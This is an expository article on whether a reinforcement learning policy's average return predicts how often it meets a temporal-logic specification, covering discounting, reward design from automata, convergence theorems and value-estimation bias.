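# Does a reinforcement learning policy's average value in training predict how often it meets its specification in deployment?

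## Value, specification and satisfaction probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a real machine, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Developers report progress as the average total reward, but the people who deploy the agent usually want to know how often it will do what the job requires under working conditions. For example, an agent that drives a warehouse cart might earn reward for progress towards the loading bay, while the warehouse's owner wants to know how often the cart arrives on time without hitting anything.

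### From states and actions to value

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution $p_0$ over start states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy.

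One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes the probability of an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps as a product. Without the factor for random rewards it reads

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Any average or frequency over episodes depends on the environment's start states and transitions as well as the policy, so it describes the policy under those conditions.

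The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t .$$

Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favours agents that finish sooner. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for finishing is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the discount, which is harmless when episodes have a fixed maximum length.

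Chance enters every episode, so the return varies from one to the next. The value of a policy is its average:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0}[V_\pi(s_0)].$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the value from one start state, $s$. Averaging it over start states gives $J(\pi)$, a single number for the whole policy.

Nobody can read $J(\pi)$ off a trained network. What developers have is an estimate, and it comes from one of two places. Many algorithms train a second function alongside the policy, the critic, which predicts the return from a state, or from a state and an action. A common learning rule for the critic is

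$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. After each step the rule moves the prediction for $s$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state $s'$. The target thus contains another of the critic's own predictions, and an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it. The other source is plain sampling: run the policy for many episodes and take the mean of the returns.

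A sampled mean return depends on which episodes are averaged. Papers most often show the training curve, which is the mean return of the episodes the algorithm collected while it was still learning. The agent explores during those episodes. Under the simplest scheme, it takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability $\epsilon$. In *PyDSMC*, which introduces a software tool for evaluating trained agents, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues argue that the curve misstates the finished policy's performance partly because the agent explores, each point rests on few samples, and the policy changes while those samples are collected. On several standard tasks, they also ran separate evaluation episodes throughout training, with exploration switched off. The training and evaluation curves mostly lay outside each other's 95% confidence intervals. On a racing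 task and a grid-navigation task, the two curves also peaked at different times, and the policy from the peak of the training curve performed well below the best policy of the same run. The training curve was good enough in some cases, but the researchers say these were rare and that they had searched for them.

### Specifications and how often a policy meets them

A specification is a condition that each episode either meets or violates. For the warehouse cart, a safety condition might be "never crash" and a reachability condition might be "reach the loading bay within 200 steps". An episode in which the cart is still one metre short of the bay at step 200 violates the reachability condition, just as an episode in which the cart never moves does.

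Researchers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses a version for episodes of finite length. Each state carries labels such as "goal" or "hole", the symbol $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some step" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step", so that

$$\varphi = \mathsf{F}\,\text{goal} \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{hole}$$

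requires the agent to reach the goal eventually and to stay out of holes throughout. The formula can refer only to what the labels record. If no label distinguishes a gentle bump from a crash, no specification over those labels can either.

Conditions also differ in when a violation becomes certain. A crash is a violation as soon as it happens. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) define a safety formula as one where every violation has a "bad prefix", a finite opening stretch of the episode that no continuation can repair. By that definition, the cart's reachability condition is also a safety formula when it has a deadline, because 200 steps without arrival are a bad prefix. Without a deadline, and with no end to the episode, "reach the loading bay" has no bad prefix, because the cart might always arrive later.

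The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that one of its episodes meets the specification. Let $X$ be 1 for an episode that does and 0 for one that does not. Then

$$P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi) = \Pr_\pi(\tau \models \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[X],$$

where $\tau \models \varphi$ means that episode $\tau$ meets $\varphi$. Gros and colleagues treat return and goal-reaching in just this way, as two averages over the same runs. The value averages $G$ and the satisfaction probability averages $X$. If every episode's return equals its $X$, the two averages are identical, and some researchers build rewards from specifications to get close to that. Otherwise the relation depends on what else the reward pays for.

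In their grid-navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal among three moving obstacles. It earned $1 - 0.9\cdot\text{steps}/144$ on arrival, $-1$ for a collision and 0 otherwise. The trained agent reached the goal in 49% of episodes and had a measured collision probability of zero, but its mean undiscounted return was only 0.25 (0.14 with $\gamma=0.99$). If only the successful episodes earned anything, each earned about 0.51 on average, which corresponds to arriving after about 78 steps. In the other episodes, the agent often stood still until time ran out. On a simplified driving task, an agent with a mean return of 208.79 had an 84% chance of reaching the finish and an 8% chance of crashing into a wall. Those probabilities can't be recovered from the mean return alone.

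Bacchiani lists four ways to use the specification. A developer can keep it out of training and check it only at the end, turn it into a reward for success, turn it into a graded signal for getting closer to success, or run it beside the agent as a monitor that may block actions but does not change the reward.

### Three questions about the same number

"Does value predict satisfaction?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to another.

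It can be a question about frequency: if the value is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, does the policy meet the specification in about 90% of episodes? Sometimes the value at least sets a floor. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives rewards from task specifications, works with a score $U$ for each episode. $U$ equals the return plus a constant that depends only on the start state, and it is never positive when the episode violates the specification. Write $U^*$ for the highest score that any possible episode can earn, and assume that it is positive and finite. Violating episodes then add at most zero to the average and satisfying ones at most $U^*$ each, so

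$$P_{\text{sat}} \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*}.$$

The lower bound can be far below the actual probability of satisfaction. For example, a hypothetical policy might meet the specification in every episode, but by a small margin that scores only 0.3 out of a maximum of 1. The bound would then be 30%, although the policy satisfies the specification 100% of the time.

The question can also be about ranking, that is, whether policy B meets the specification more often than policy A when B has the higher value. This is all someone needs to know to pick the better of two policies. Values could be poor estimates of satisfaction probability and still rank policies perfectly, for instance if the probability were always the square of the value. But the bound just given doesn't help with ranking. Suppose B scores 0.9 in 80% of its episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average of 0.72 is higher than the careful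 policy's 0.3, even though B fails in 20% of its episodes and the careful policy never fails. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* points out this possibility for stochastic tasks.

Discounting alone can produce the same reversal. Suppose the cart earns 1 on arrival and nothing else, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that always arrives at step 200 has a value of $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ and a satisfaction probability of 1. A policy that arrives at step 20 in half of its episodes and never in the others has a value of about 0.41 and a satisfaction probability of 0.5. *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, with a suitable reward and discount factor, the highest-value policy satisfies the specification whenever that is possible. The paper also notes that the theorem does not guarantee that a policy with the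 highest value has the highest satisfaction probability.

The third meaning is whether a high value shows that the policy cannot violate the specification. Even a correct frequency doesn't show this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write a requirement as $\mathbb{P}_{\ge\lambda}(\varphi)$, "meet $\varphi$ with probability at least $\lambda$", and a policy that passes with $\lambda = 0.99$ may still fail once in a hundred episodes. Ruling out violations requires showing that every possible episode meets the specification, including those from start states that almost never come up. If the cart always crashes from one position, and that position comes up once in 10,000 starts, the crash can lower a value on the 0-to-1 scale by at most 0.0001, which is too little to see on a training curve.

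### Splitting the gap

Suppose a developer has a value estimate and wants to know how far it lies from the frequency that counts, the satisfaction probability in deployment. To compare them at all, the value has to run from 0 to 1. With $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ as the lowest and highest possible returns, let

$$V = \frac{J(\pi) - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}},$$

and let $\hat V$ be the estimate of it on the same scale. Write $S_{\text{train}}$ for the satisfaction probability of the finished policy under the conditions of training and $S_{\text{dep}}$ for its satisfaction probability in deployment. Then

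$$S_{\text{dep}} - \hat V = \underbrace{(V - \hat V)}_{(a)} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{train}} - V)}_{(b)} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{dep}} - S_{\text{train}})}_{(c)}.$$

The equation holds because the middle terms cancel, and it is useful because each bracket changes only one thing. Part (a) is the error in the critic's or the sample mean's estimate of the value. Part (b) is the difference between what is rewarded and what the specification requires. Part (c) is the effect of moving the same policy from training to deployment.

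With invented numbers for the cart, let the estimate be 0.97, the true value 0.92, satisfaction in training conditions 0.88 and satisfaction in deployment 0.70. Then

$$0.70 - 0.97 = (0.92-0.97) + (0.88-0.92) + (0.70-0.88) = -0.05 - 0.04 - 0.18 = -0.27.$$

The developer expected 3 failures in 100 runs and got 30. Before deployment, the developer could have run the frozen policy on fresh episodes in the training simulator. This would have measured both the true value and the training satisfaction, up to sampling error, and revealed the first 0.09 of the gap. Only testing the cart in the warehouse, or in something close to it, could have revealed the remaining 0.18, two thirds of the total.

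The parts can also cancel. If the reward were stricter than the specification, the true value could be 0.92 while the satisfaction probability in training was 0.97. Part (b) would then be $+0.05$ and would exactly offset part (a). The estimate would match the satisfaction probability by chance, and a more accurate critic would make the match worse.

Part (b) calls for some caution because it depends on the choice of scale. In the grid-navigation task of Gros and colleagues, possible returns run from $-1$ to 1, so the mean return of 0.25 becomes a scaled value of 0.625. The goal-reaching probability is 0.49, which makes part (b) about $-0.14$. Because this agent never collides, someone might instead use a scale from 0 to 1, which would change part (b) to $+0.24$, reversing its sign for the same policy. Part (c) doesn't depend on the scale because both of its terms are frequencies.

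The order of the steps is also a convention. One could change from training to deployment conditions first and then switch from value to satisfaction. The total would still be $-0.27$, but the shares attributed to the reward and to the change in conditions could differ.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change between training and deployment: the start states, the way a state produces an observation, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward. Implementation covers such things as numerical precision and the hardware that runs the network, which can alter the agent's actions even though its learned parameters stay the same. Unlike the other four, a change in the reward cannot affect how often a frozen policy meets the specification,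 provided the policy does not take the reward as an input. The policy acts exactly as before, although its value may change a great deal.

A perfect score in training conditions does not bound part (c) either. Bacchiani describes a small grid world where the specification is to reach the goal, avoid the holes, and follow any "act" event with a "reset". Two eight-move routes reach the goal with the same return and a satisfaction probability of 1. One triggers the event and performs the reset. The other never triggers the event, so it meets the specification without having to reset. If deployment makes the event unavoidable, the record of the second route doesn't show whether a reset would follow.

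People who work on these systems disagree about how much the gap between value and satisfaction probability matters in practice. One view is that the two coincide, or nearly so, when the reward comes from the specification itself. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, for one such reward, the value approaches the satisfaction probability as the discount factor approaches 1. A more practical view, implicit in deploying the agent from the peak of its training curve, is that value estimates can be wrong as frequencies as long as they are accurate enough to choose between policies. The sceptical view, which Gros and colleagues share, is that value is not a reliable guide to either the satisfaction probability or the choice of policy, and that anyone who wants to know how often a policy meets its specification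 has to measure that frequency directly, with a stated margin of error, or prove a bound on it.

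## The view that value equals satisfaction when the reward comes from the specification

People who hold this view locate the problem in the choice of reward. A reward that also pays for speed or smoothness produces values that drift away from the satisfaction probability, and the remedy is to derive the reward from the specification and nothing else. The simplest such reward pays 1 at the end of an episode that met the specification and 0 at every other moment. Without a discount, the return $G$ of each episode then equals its success indicator $X$, so

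$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi).$$

The identity holds for every policy, including bad and half-trained ones. A value of 0.93 means that the policy meets the specification in 93% of episodes, and of two policies, the one with the higher value always meets it more often. The identity also holds state by state: $V_\pi(s)$ is the probability that an episode starting from $s$ will succeed. The numbers 0 and 1 are a convenience. If every satisfying episode has the return $g_1$ and every violating episode has a lower return $g_0$, then

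$$J(\pi) = g_0 + (g_1 - g_0)\,P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi),$$

so with returns of 1 and $-1$, a value of 0.8 corresponds to a satisfaction probability of 0.9. Trouble starts when returns vary within one of the two groups, for example because early arrival earns a bonus.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, build the identity into their definitions: the value of a temporal-logic objective is the probability of satisfying the formula. The computations match too. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, reduce the highest achievable probability of satisfying a formula to the highest probability of reaching a set of target states. They compute it by repeating

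$$P(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} P(s',a'),$$

starting from 1 on the target states and 0 elsewhere. This is the usual update for the value of an action, with no reward along the way and no discount. It requires the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent does not have. The methods below work from sampled transitions instead.

### From a formula to a reward

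The current state of the environment often does not show what an episode has achieved so far, so something else has to keep track of it. Suppose the warehouse cart must go back and forth between the pallet rack and the loading bay forever without crashing. When it is in the aisle between them, its position is not enough to determine which one it should visit next.

An automaton supplies the missing memory. It has a finite number of states and moves between them according to fixed rules as it reads the labels of each environment state. The cart's automaton needs three states. It starts in "fetching" and moves to "delivering" when it reads the label "rack". The label "bay" then takes it back to "fetching". The label "crash" sends it from either state to "failed", which it cannot leave. The move from "delivering" back to "fetching" is the accepting transition, and the cart meets its specification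 exactly when that transition occurs infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of acceptance rule is called a Büchi automaton, and software can build one from a temporal-logic formula.

Some formulas need an automaton that guesses. One example is "eventually enter area $a$ and stay there for ever, or do the same in area $b$", because no finite part of an episode shows that the final stay has begun. A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton handles this by giving the agent an extra action that declares that the final stay starts now. After that, the automaton is deterministic, and leaving the area leads to failure. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent cannot take back a wrong guess within an episode but can guess differently in the next one.

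The agent then learns in the product of the environment and the automaton, whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. When the agent takes an action, the environment draws the next state $s'$ as before, and the automaton moves from $q$ to $q'$ according to the labels of $s$. The transition probabilities don't need to be known, because the simulator generates $s'$ and the automaton's rules determine $q'$. However, the product has more states than the environment. In one task from the same paper, a robot must check on a baby, return to its charger, avoid a danger zone and alert an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton for that specification has 47 states, and its product with the grid world has 940.

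A reward of 1 for every accepting transition favors policies that make such transitions more often, but their frequency doesn't affect whether the specification is met. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is sure to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that makes an accepting transition at every step in half of its runs and never in the others. The first policy earns 0.1 per step and satisfies the specification with probability 1, while the second earns an average of 0.5 per step but satisfies it with probability 0.5.

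A method from 2014 failed in another way. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) credits it as the first to use temporal logic as an objective for model-free learning. The method used Rabin automata, whose acceptance rule consists of several pairs of good and bad transitions, and gave each pair its own reward. Hahn and colleagues built a counterexample with four cells, of which two are acceptable places to stay for ever and one is forbidden. Each move lands at random in one of two neighbouring cells. The best policy stays in whichever acceptable cell it reaches first, and it always satisfies the specification. But each reward is given for only one of the acceptable cells, so an agent that maximises it leaves the other and risks entering the forbidden cell. If each move is equally likely to land in either neighbouring cell, the agent satisfies the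 specification in only two thirds of its runs.

### What discounting does

The identity needs $\gamma = 1$, but learning without a discount can settle on false values. When a step earns no reward, the learner's target for the current state is its own prediction for the next state. If all predictions start at 1, every target is at least 1, and the learner never lowers any prediction, even for states from which success is impossible. A discount below 1 removes these false solutions, because predictions that no reward supports shrink at every update. This is one reason practitioners discount even when the speed of success doesn't matter.

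The drawback is that a fast policy can outrank a more reliable one, as in the earlier example of the cart. Suppose policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.90 and takes 5 steps, while policy B reaches it with probability 0.99 and takes 20. With a reward of 1 on arrival, their values are $0.90\,\gamma^5$ and $0.99\,\gamma^{20}$.

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
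| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.35 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.81 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.97 | B |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |

The order flips where the two values are equal, at

$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{0.90}{0.99}\right)^{1/15} \approx 0.994.$$

If the discount factor is below that threshold, an agent that maximises value learns the policy that fails ten times as often. Above it, the values rank the policies correctly but slightly understate how often they succeed. The threshold moves towards 1 as the success rates get closer or the delay grows. If A succeeded with probability 0.98 and B needed 200 more steps than A, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.99995. A developer needs the policies' success rates and arrival times to compute the threshold, but training is supposed to discover these.

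### What the limit theorems promise

Two lines of work prove that a good enough setting always exists, at least when the environment has finitely many states and actions.

Hahn and colleagues add one extra state to the product, a sink that pays 1 per step for ever. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues as before with probability $\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a number just below 1. The value of a policy, measured as long-run average reward, is then its probability $p_\zeta$ of ever reaching the sink. A policy that makes accepting transitions for ever reaches it with certainty, because the chance of escaping it $k$ times is $\zeta^k$, which goes to 0. A policy that makes a few accepting transitions and then gets stuck reaches it only with a small probability. Write $P_{\text{acc}}$ for the probability that the automaton accepts the policy's run, which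 equals the satisfaction probability if the agent guesses well, and $f$ for the expected number of accepting transitions before the policy settles into a set of states it never leaves. Then

$$P_{\text{acc}} \;\le\; p_\zeta \;\le\; P_{\text{acc}} + (1-\zeta)\,f .$$

So this value overstates satisfaction, whereas a plain discount on a reward for arrival understates it. The theorem follows from the inequality. If the best policy's satisfaction probability exceeds the next best policy's by $\delta$, and $(1-\zeta)f < \delta$ for every policy, then no inferior policy can have a higher value than the best one. With $f = 50$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\zeta$ has to exceed 0.9998.

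In one of their experiments, an agent chose between two chains of states. The first had many accepting transitions but ended in a place without any, so its true satisfaction probability was 0. The second had none on the way but ended in a place that accepts forever, so its satisfaction probability was 1. In theory the second chain has the higher value for every $\zeta$, but the learner could not tell the two apart when $\zeta$ was small. With 20 accepting transitions on the way and $\zeta = 0.5$, the first chain would have a value of $1 - 0.5^{20}$, or 0.999999. The learned policy therefore mixed the two chains and satisfied the specification half the time. As $\zeta$ rose, the learner came to rank the chains correctly and satisfaction jumped from 0.5 to 1. This happened well before its value for the first chain fell to the true satisfaction probability of 0, which it did only at $\zeta =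 0.9999$.

They also compared the learned probabilities with those of a model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities exactly from a full description of the environment. The two agreed in all 21 test environments, the largest of which had 122 states. This agreement is evidence for the view, but the test was easy because in 19 of the 21 environments the best achievable probability was exactly 1.

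*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar guarantee with two discount factors. Each visit to an accepting state earns $1-\gamma_B$ and applies the discount $\gamma_B$. All other states earn nothing and apply a discount $\gamma$ that is much closer to 1. Suppose a policy runs round a loop for ever, with one accepting state and $n$ other states in each lap. Its value at the accepting state is

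$$v = (1-\gamma_B) + \gamma_B\gamma^n v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n}.$$

The policy satisfies the specification with certainty, so $v$ should be 1. With $n = 20$ and the paper's settings of $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$, $v$ is 0.98. If both discounts were 0.99, it would be 0.05. Value therefore converges to satisfaction probability only if $1-\gamma$ shrinks faster than $1-\gamma_B$ as both discounts approach 1. A finite environment has finitely many policies of the relevant kind, so above some threshold for $\gamma$, the highest-value policy also has the highest satisfaction probability.

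In the paper's grid world, the shortest route to a safe resting cell had a 20% risk of entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, the agent learned a detour that avoids the unsafe cells altogether.

Both theorems show that a threshold exists but don't give its value. In the proof by Hahn and colleagues, the threshold depends on $f$ and $\delta$. In the other, it depends on the smallest difference in satisfaction between any two policies and on how fast the values converge. All of these depend on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. In practice, people usually pick a large number without knowing whether it is large enough.

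### Why no setting works everywhere

A small example shows how badly a fixed discount can fail. A hasty policy reaches the goal at the first step with probability 0.99 and otherwise never does. A patient policy sits in a waiting room, from which it reaches the goal with probability $q$ at each step. However small $q$ is, the patient policy arrives eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 1. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the values are

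$$V_{\text{hasty}} = 0.99\,\gamma, \qquad V_{\text{patient}} = \frac{q\gamma}{1-(1-q)\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $q = 0.01$, the patient policy has a value of 0.909 and the other policy has 0.989, which is the wrong order. The patient policy has the higher value only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9999, or about 0.999999 if $q$ is 0.0001. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the patient policy has the lower value if $q$ is small enough.

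Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem if the environment's states and actions stay the same. For any such reward, even one that depends on the whole history of the episode, an environment like this one can have transition probabilities for which the highest-value policy is not the one most likely to reach the goal. When $q = 0$, waiting never succeeds, so the reward must give immediate arrival a higher value than endless waiting, by some margin. If $q$ then rises to a tiny positive number, the satisfaction probability of waiting jumps from 0 to 1, but its discounted value hardly changes, because nearly all of that value comes from an early period when the agent is almost certainly still waiting. A hasty policy with a success probability just below 1 therefore still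 has a higher value than waiting.

The same leap limits what an agent can learn from a finite amount of experience. Under the standard guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the learned policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of interactions fixed in advance, whatever the transition probabilities are. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Yang and colleagues prove that a temporal-logic formula allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides whether an episode satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 200 steps" meets this condition, but "reach the goal eventually" and "never crash" do not when episodes have no end. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety specifications such as "never crash".

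Yang and colleagues explain the result with two environments that an agent cannot tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability $p$ per step, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$ per step, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action does which. The right action eventually succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one never does. In $N$ interactions, the chance of seeing anything happen is at most

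$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

which is about 1% for $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 10{,}000$. In the other 99% of cases, the agent has learned nothing and has to guess. More data would help for this $p$, but no $N$ chosen in advance is enough for every $p$.

This theorem is about finding a good policy, and it doesn't contradict the identity between value and satisfaction probability. But the example is equally a problem for evaluating a policy. "Always take the first action" has a satisfaction probability of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and 10,000 interactions will usually look the same in both. The policy's true value still equals its satisfaction probability, but an evaluator can't reliably determine either from those interactions.

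### Average reward, counters and deadlines

One way to defend the view is to drop discounting and use the long-run average reward per step. For reaching a goal, the reward is 0 until the agent arrives and 1 at every step afterwards, so a run's long-run average is 1 if the agent ever arrives, however late, and 0 if it never does. For staying safe, the reward is 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues prove that the value then equals the satisfaction probability for every policy in every environment. In the example with policies A and B, the long-run averages are 0.90 and 0.99.

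The method does not carry over directly to specifications that require an event to happen infinitely often. Alur and colleagues show that no single reward rule based only on labels works for these specifications, even if the rule has a finite memory. Their argument makes the required event increasingly rare. A policy that triggers it once in a million steps satisfies the specification with certainty, but its average reward can be almost the same as that of a policy that stops triggering it altogether. In 2021 they left open whether a rule built for the particular states and actions of an environment could work. Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could, using a translation to long-run average reward that preserves optimal policies. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) addresses the same class of specifications for tasks that never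 end. The PAC result still limits all of these methods, because it applies to every learning algorithm whatever reward it uses. In addition, nobody can observe an average over an infinite run.

Others keep the discount and try to calculate a safe setting. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, add a counter to the product that records how many accepting states the agent has visited so far. Early visits earn little and later ones earn more, so a route with a few accepting states followed by a dead end is less tempting. They also give formulas for the largest permissible reward $U$ and for the discount factor:

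$$U = \frac{1}{C_{\text{rej}}}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{C_{\text{rej}}\,N + C_{\text{acc}}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{rej}}$ is the expected number of accepting states a policy visits before it gets permanently stuck, $C_{\text{acc}}$ is the expected number of non-accepting states it visits before it settles into visiting accepting states forever, and $N$ is the expected number of steps between visits to accepting states once it has settled. In the paper's main example, $C_{\text{rej}}$ and $C_{\text{acc}}$ are at most 10 and $N$ is 1, which gives $U = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$.

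Their experiments used a model checker to compute the exact satisfaction probability of each learned policy, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The agent found the best policy with $U = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, but not with $U = 0.5$ or $\gamma = 0.9$. More cautious settings did not make the results worse.

Using the formulas still requires some knowledge of the environment. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding both $C_{\text{rej}}$ and $C_{\text{acc}}$ by the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, but this can be far too low. For example, suppose an agent moves along a chain of ten states that leads to a dead end, and each step advances with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first state. If the first state is accepting, the agent visits it $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times on average before it gets stuck, while the suggested bound is $11/0.5 = 22$. A setting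 that is safe in every environment of a given size may have to be extremely close to the undiscounted case, and the closer it is, the longer learning takes. Slow learning is already a problem for the sink method. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) observe that the method's rewards arrive very late on average, so training needs long episodes, and they propose a reshaped reward to speed it up.

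The strongest practical reply is to put a deadline on the specification. Real carts have limited shifts and batteries, and few owners care what happens after infinitely many steps. With a deadline, the 0/1 reward at the end of the episode gives the exact identity at $\gamma = 1$, and false solutions disappear because every episode ends in a known reward. The PAC guarantee also holds again. In the two indistinguishable environments with $p = 10^{-6}$, an agent that must reach the goal within 200 steps succeeds with probability of about 0.0002 if it takes the right action and 0 if it takes the wrong one, so a wrong guess lowers its chance of success by only about 0.0002. In general, an event too rare to show up in training is also too rare to make much difference before the deadline, provided that training is long compared with an episode and deployment has the same probabilities. The title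 of *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* states a broader version of this result. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a run determines its value to any desired precision. Discounted returns and specifications with deadlines have this property, but specifications that only require something to happen "eventually" do not.

With a deadline, the agent has to observe the time remaining, since the best action with three steps left may differ from the best action with a hundred. The reward also comes only once, at the end. If random exploration meets the specification once in a million episodes, the agent receives zero reward for a very long time. Developers therefore often train on a hand-designed proxy reward, and a policy's value under the proxy need not equal its probability of meeting the specification.

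The view is right that part (b) of the gap, the difference between true value and satisfaction in the training environment, can be exactly zero for any specification with a deadline. In the warehouse example, removing part (b) alone would have reduced the gap only from 0.27 to 0.23. The remaining 0.23 comes from errors introduced by the value estimate and the move to deployment, and no choice of reward makes either error zero.

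## The view that value estimates are accurate enough to choose between policies

Many developers only want to pick the best of a handful of candidate policies from different training runs, settings or stages of training, so they don't need the value to be a frequency. An estimate can be far too high as long as it is too high by about the same amount for every candidate. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare applications, states that the scores only have to correlate with true performance, not match it. A developer who takes this view can accept part (a) of the gap, the error in the value estimate, if it doesn't change the order of the candidates.

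### A steadier number than the score

In an early example, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network called DQN to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps choosing the best action. The researchers wanted to know whether training was making progress, but the obvious measure, the average score per episode, was so noisy on Breakout and Seaquest that the agent hardly seemed to be improving steadily. They attributed the noise to small changes in the network's weights, which can lead the agent into quite different states.

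So they let a random policy play before training began, saved a fixed set of $N$ states, and tracked

$$\bar Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a Q(s_i,a).$$

This number rose smoothly on all seven games.

$\bar Q$ rises smoothly partly because the states never change and each $Q$ already estimates an average over possible futures, so luck in a particular test run doesn't affect it. But $\bar Q$ could rise just as smoothly if the network's estimates were becoming steadily less accurate, and the 2013 experiments included no comparison between $\bar Q$ and the returns the agent went on to collect. During training, every positive reward counted as 1 and every negative one as $-1$, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. $\bar Q$ therefore estimates a discounted sum of these adjusted rewards rather than the game score, and a large prize counts no more than a small one.

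### Why critics overestimate

DQN learns by a version of Q-learning, whose update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

It resembles the critic's rule given earlier, except that the target contains the maximum of several estimates. That maximum is biased upwards even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

Suppose that two actions in $s'$ both have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is off by 0.1, upwards or downwards with equal chance. The maximum estimate is 0.6 if at least one error is positive, which happens three times in four, and 0.4 otherwise, so its average is 0.55. With five such actions, the average is 0.594, because at least one error is almost always positive.

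Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general case. Let $n$ actions have the same true value, with independent errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The chance that all the errors lie below $x$ is $\left(\frac{x+\epsilon}{2\epsilon}\right)^n$, and from this the average of the largest error follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] = \epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

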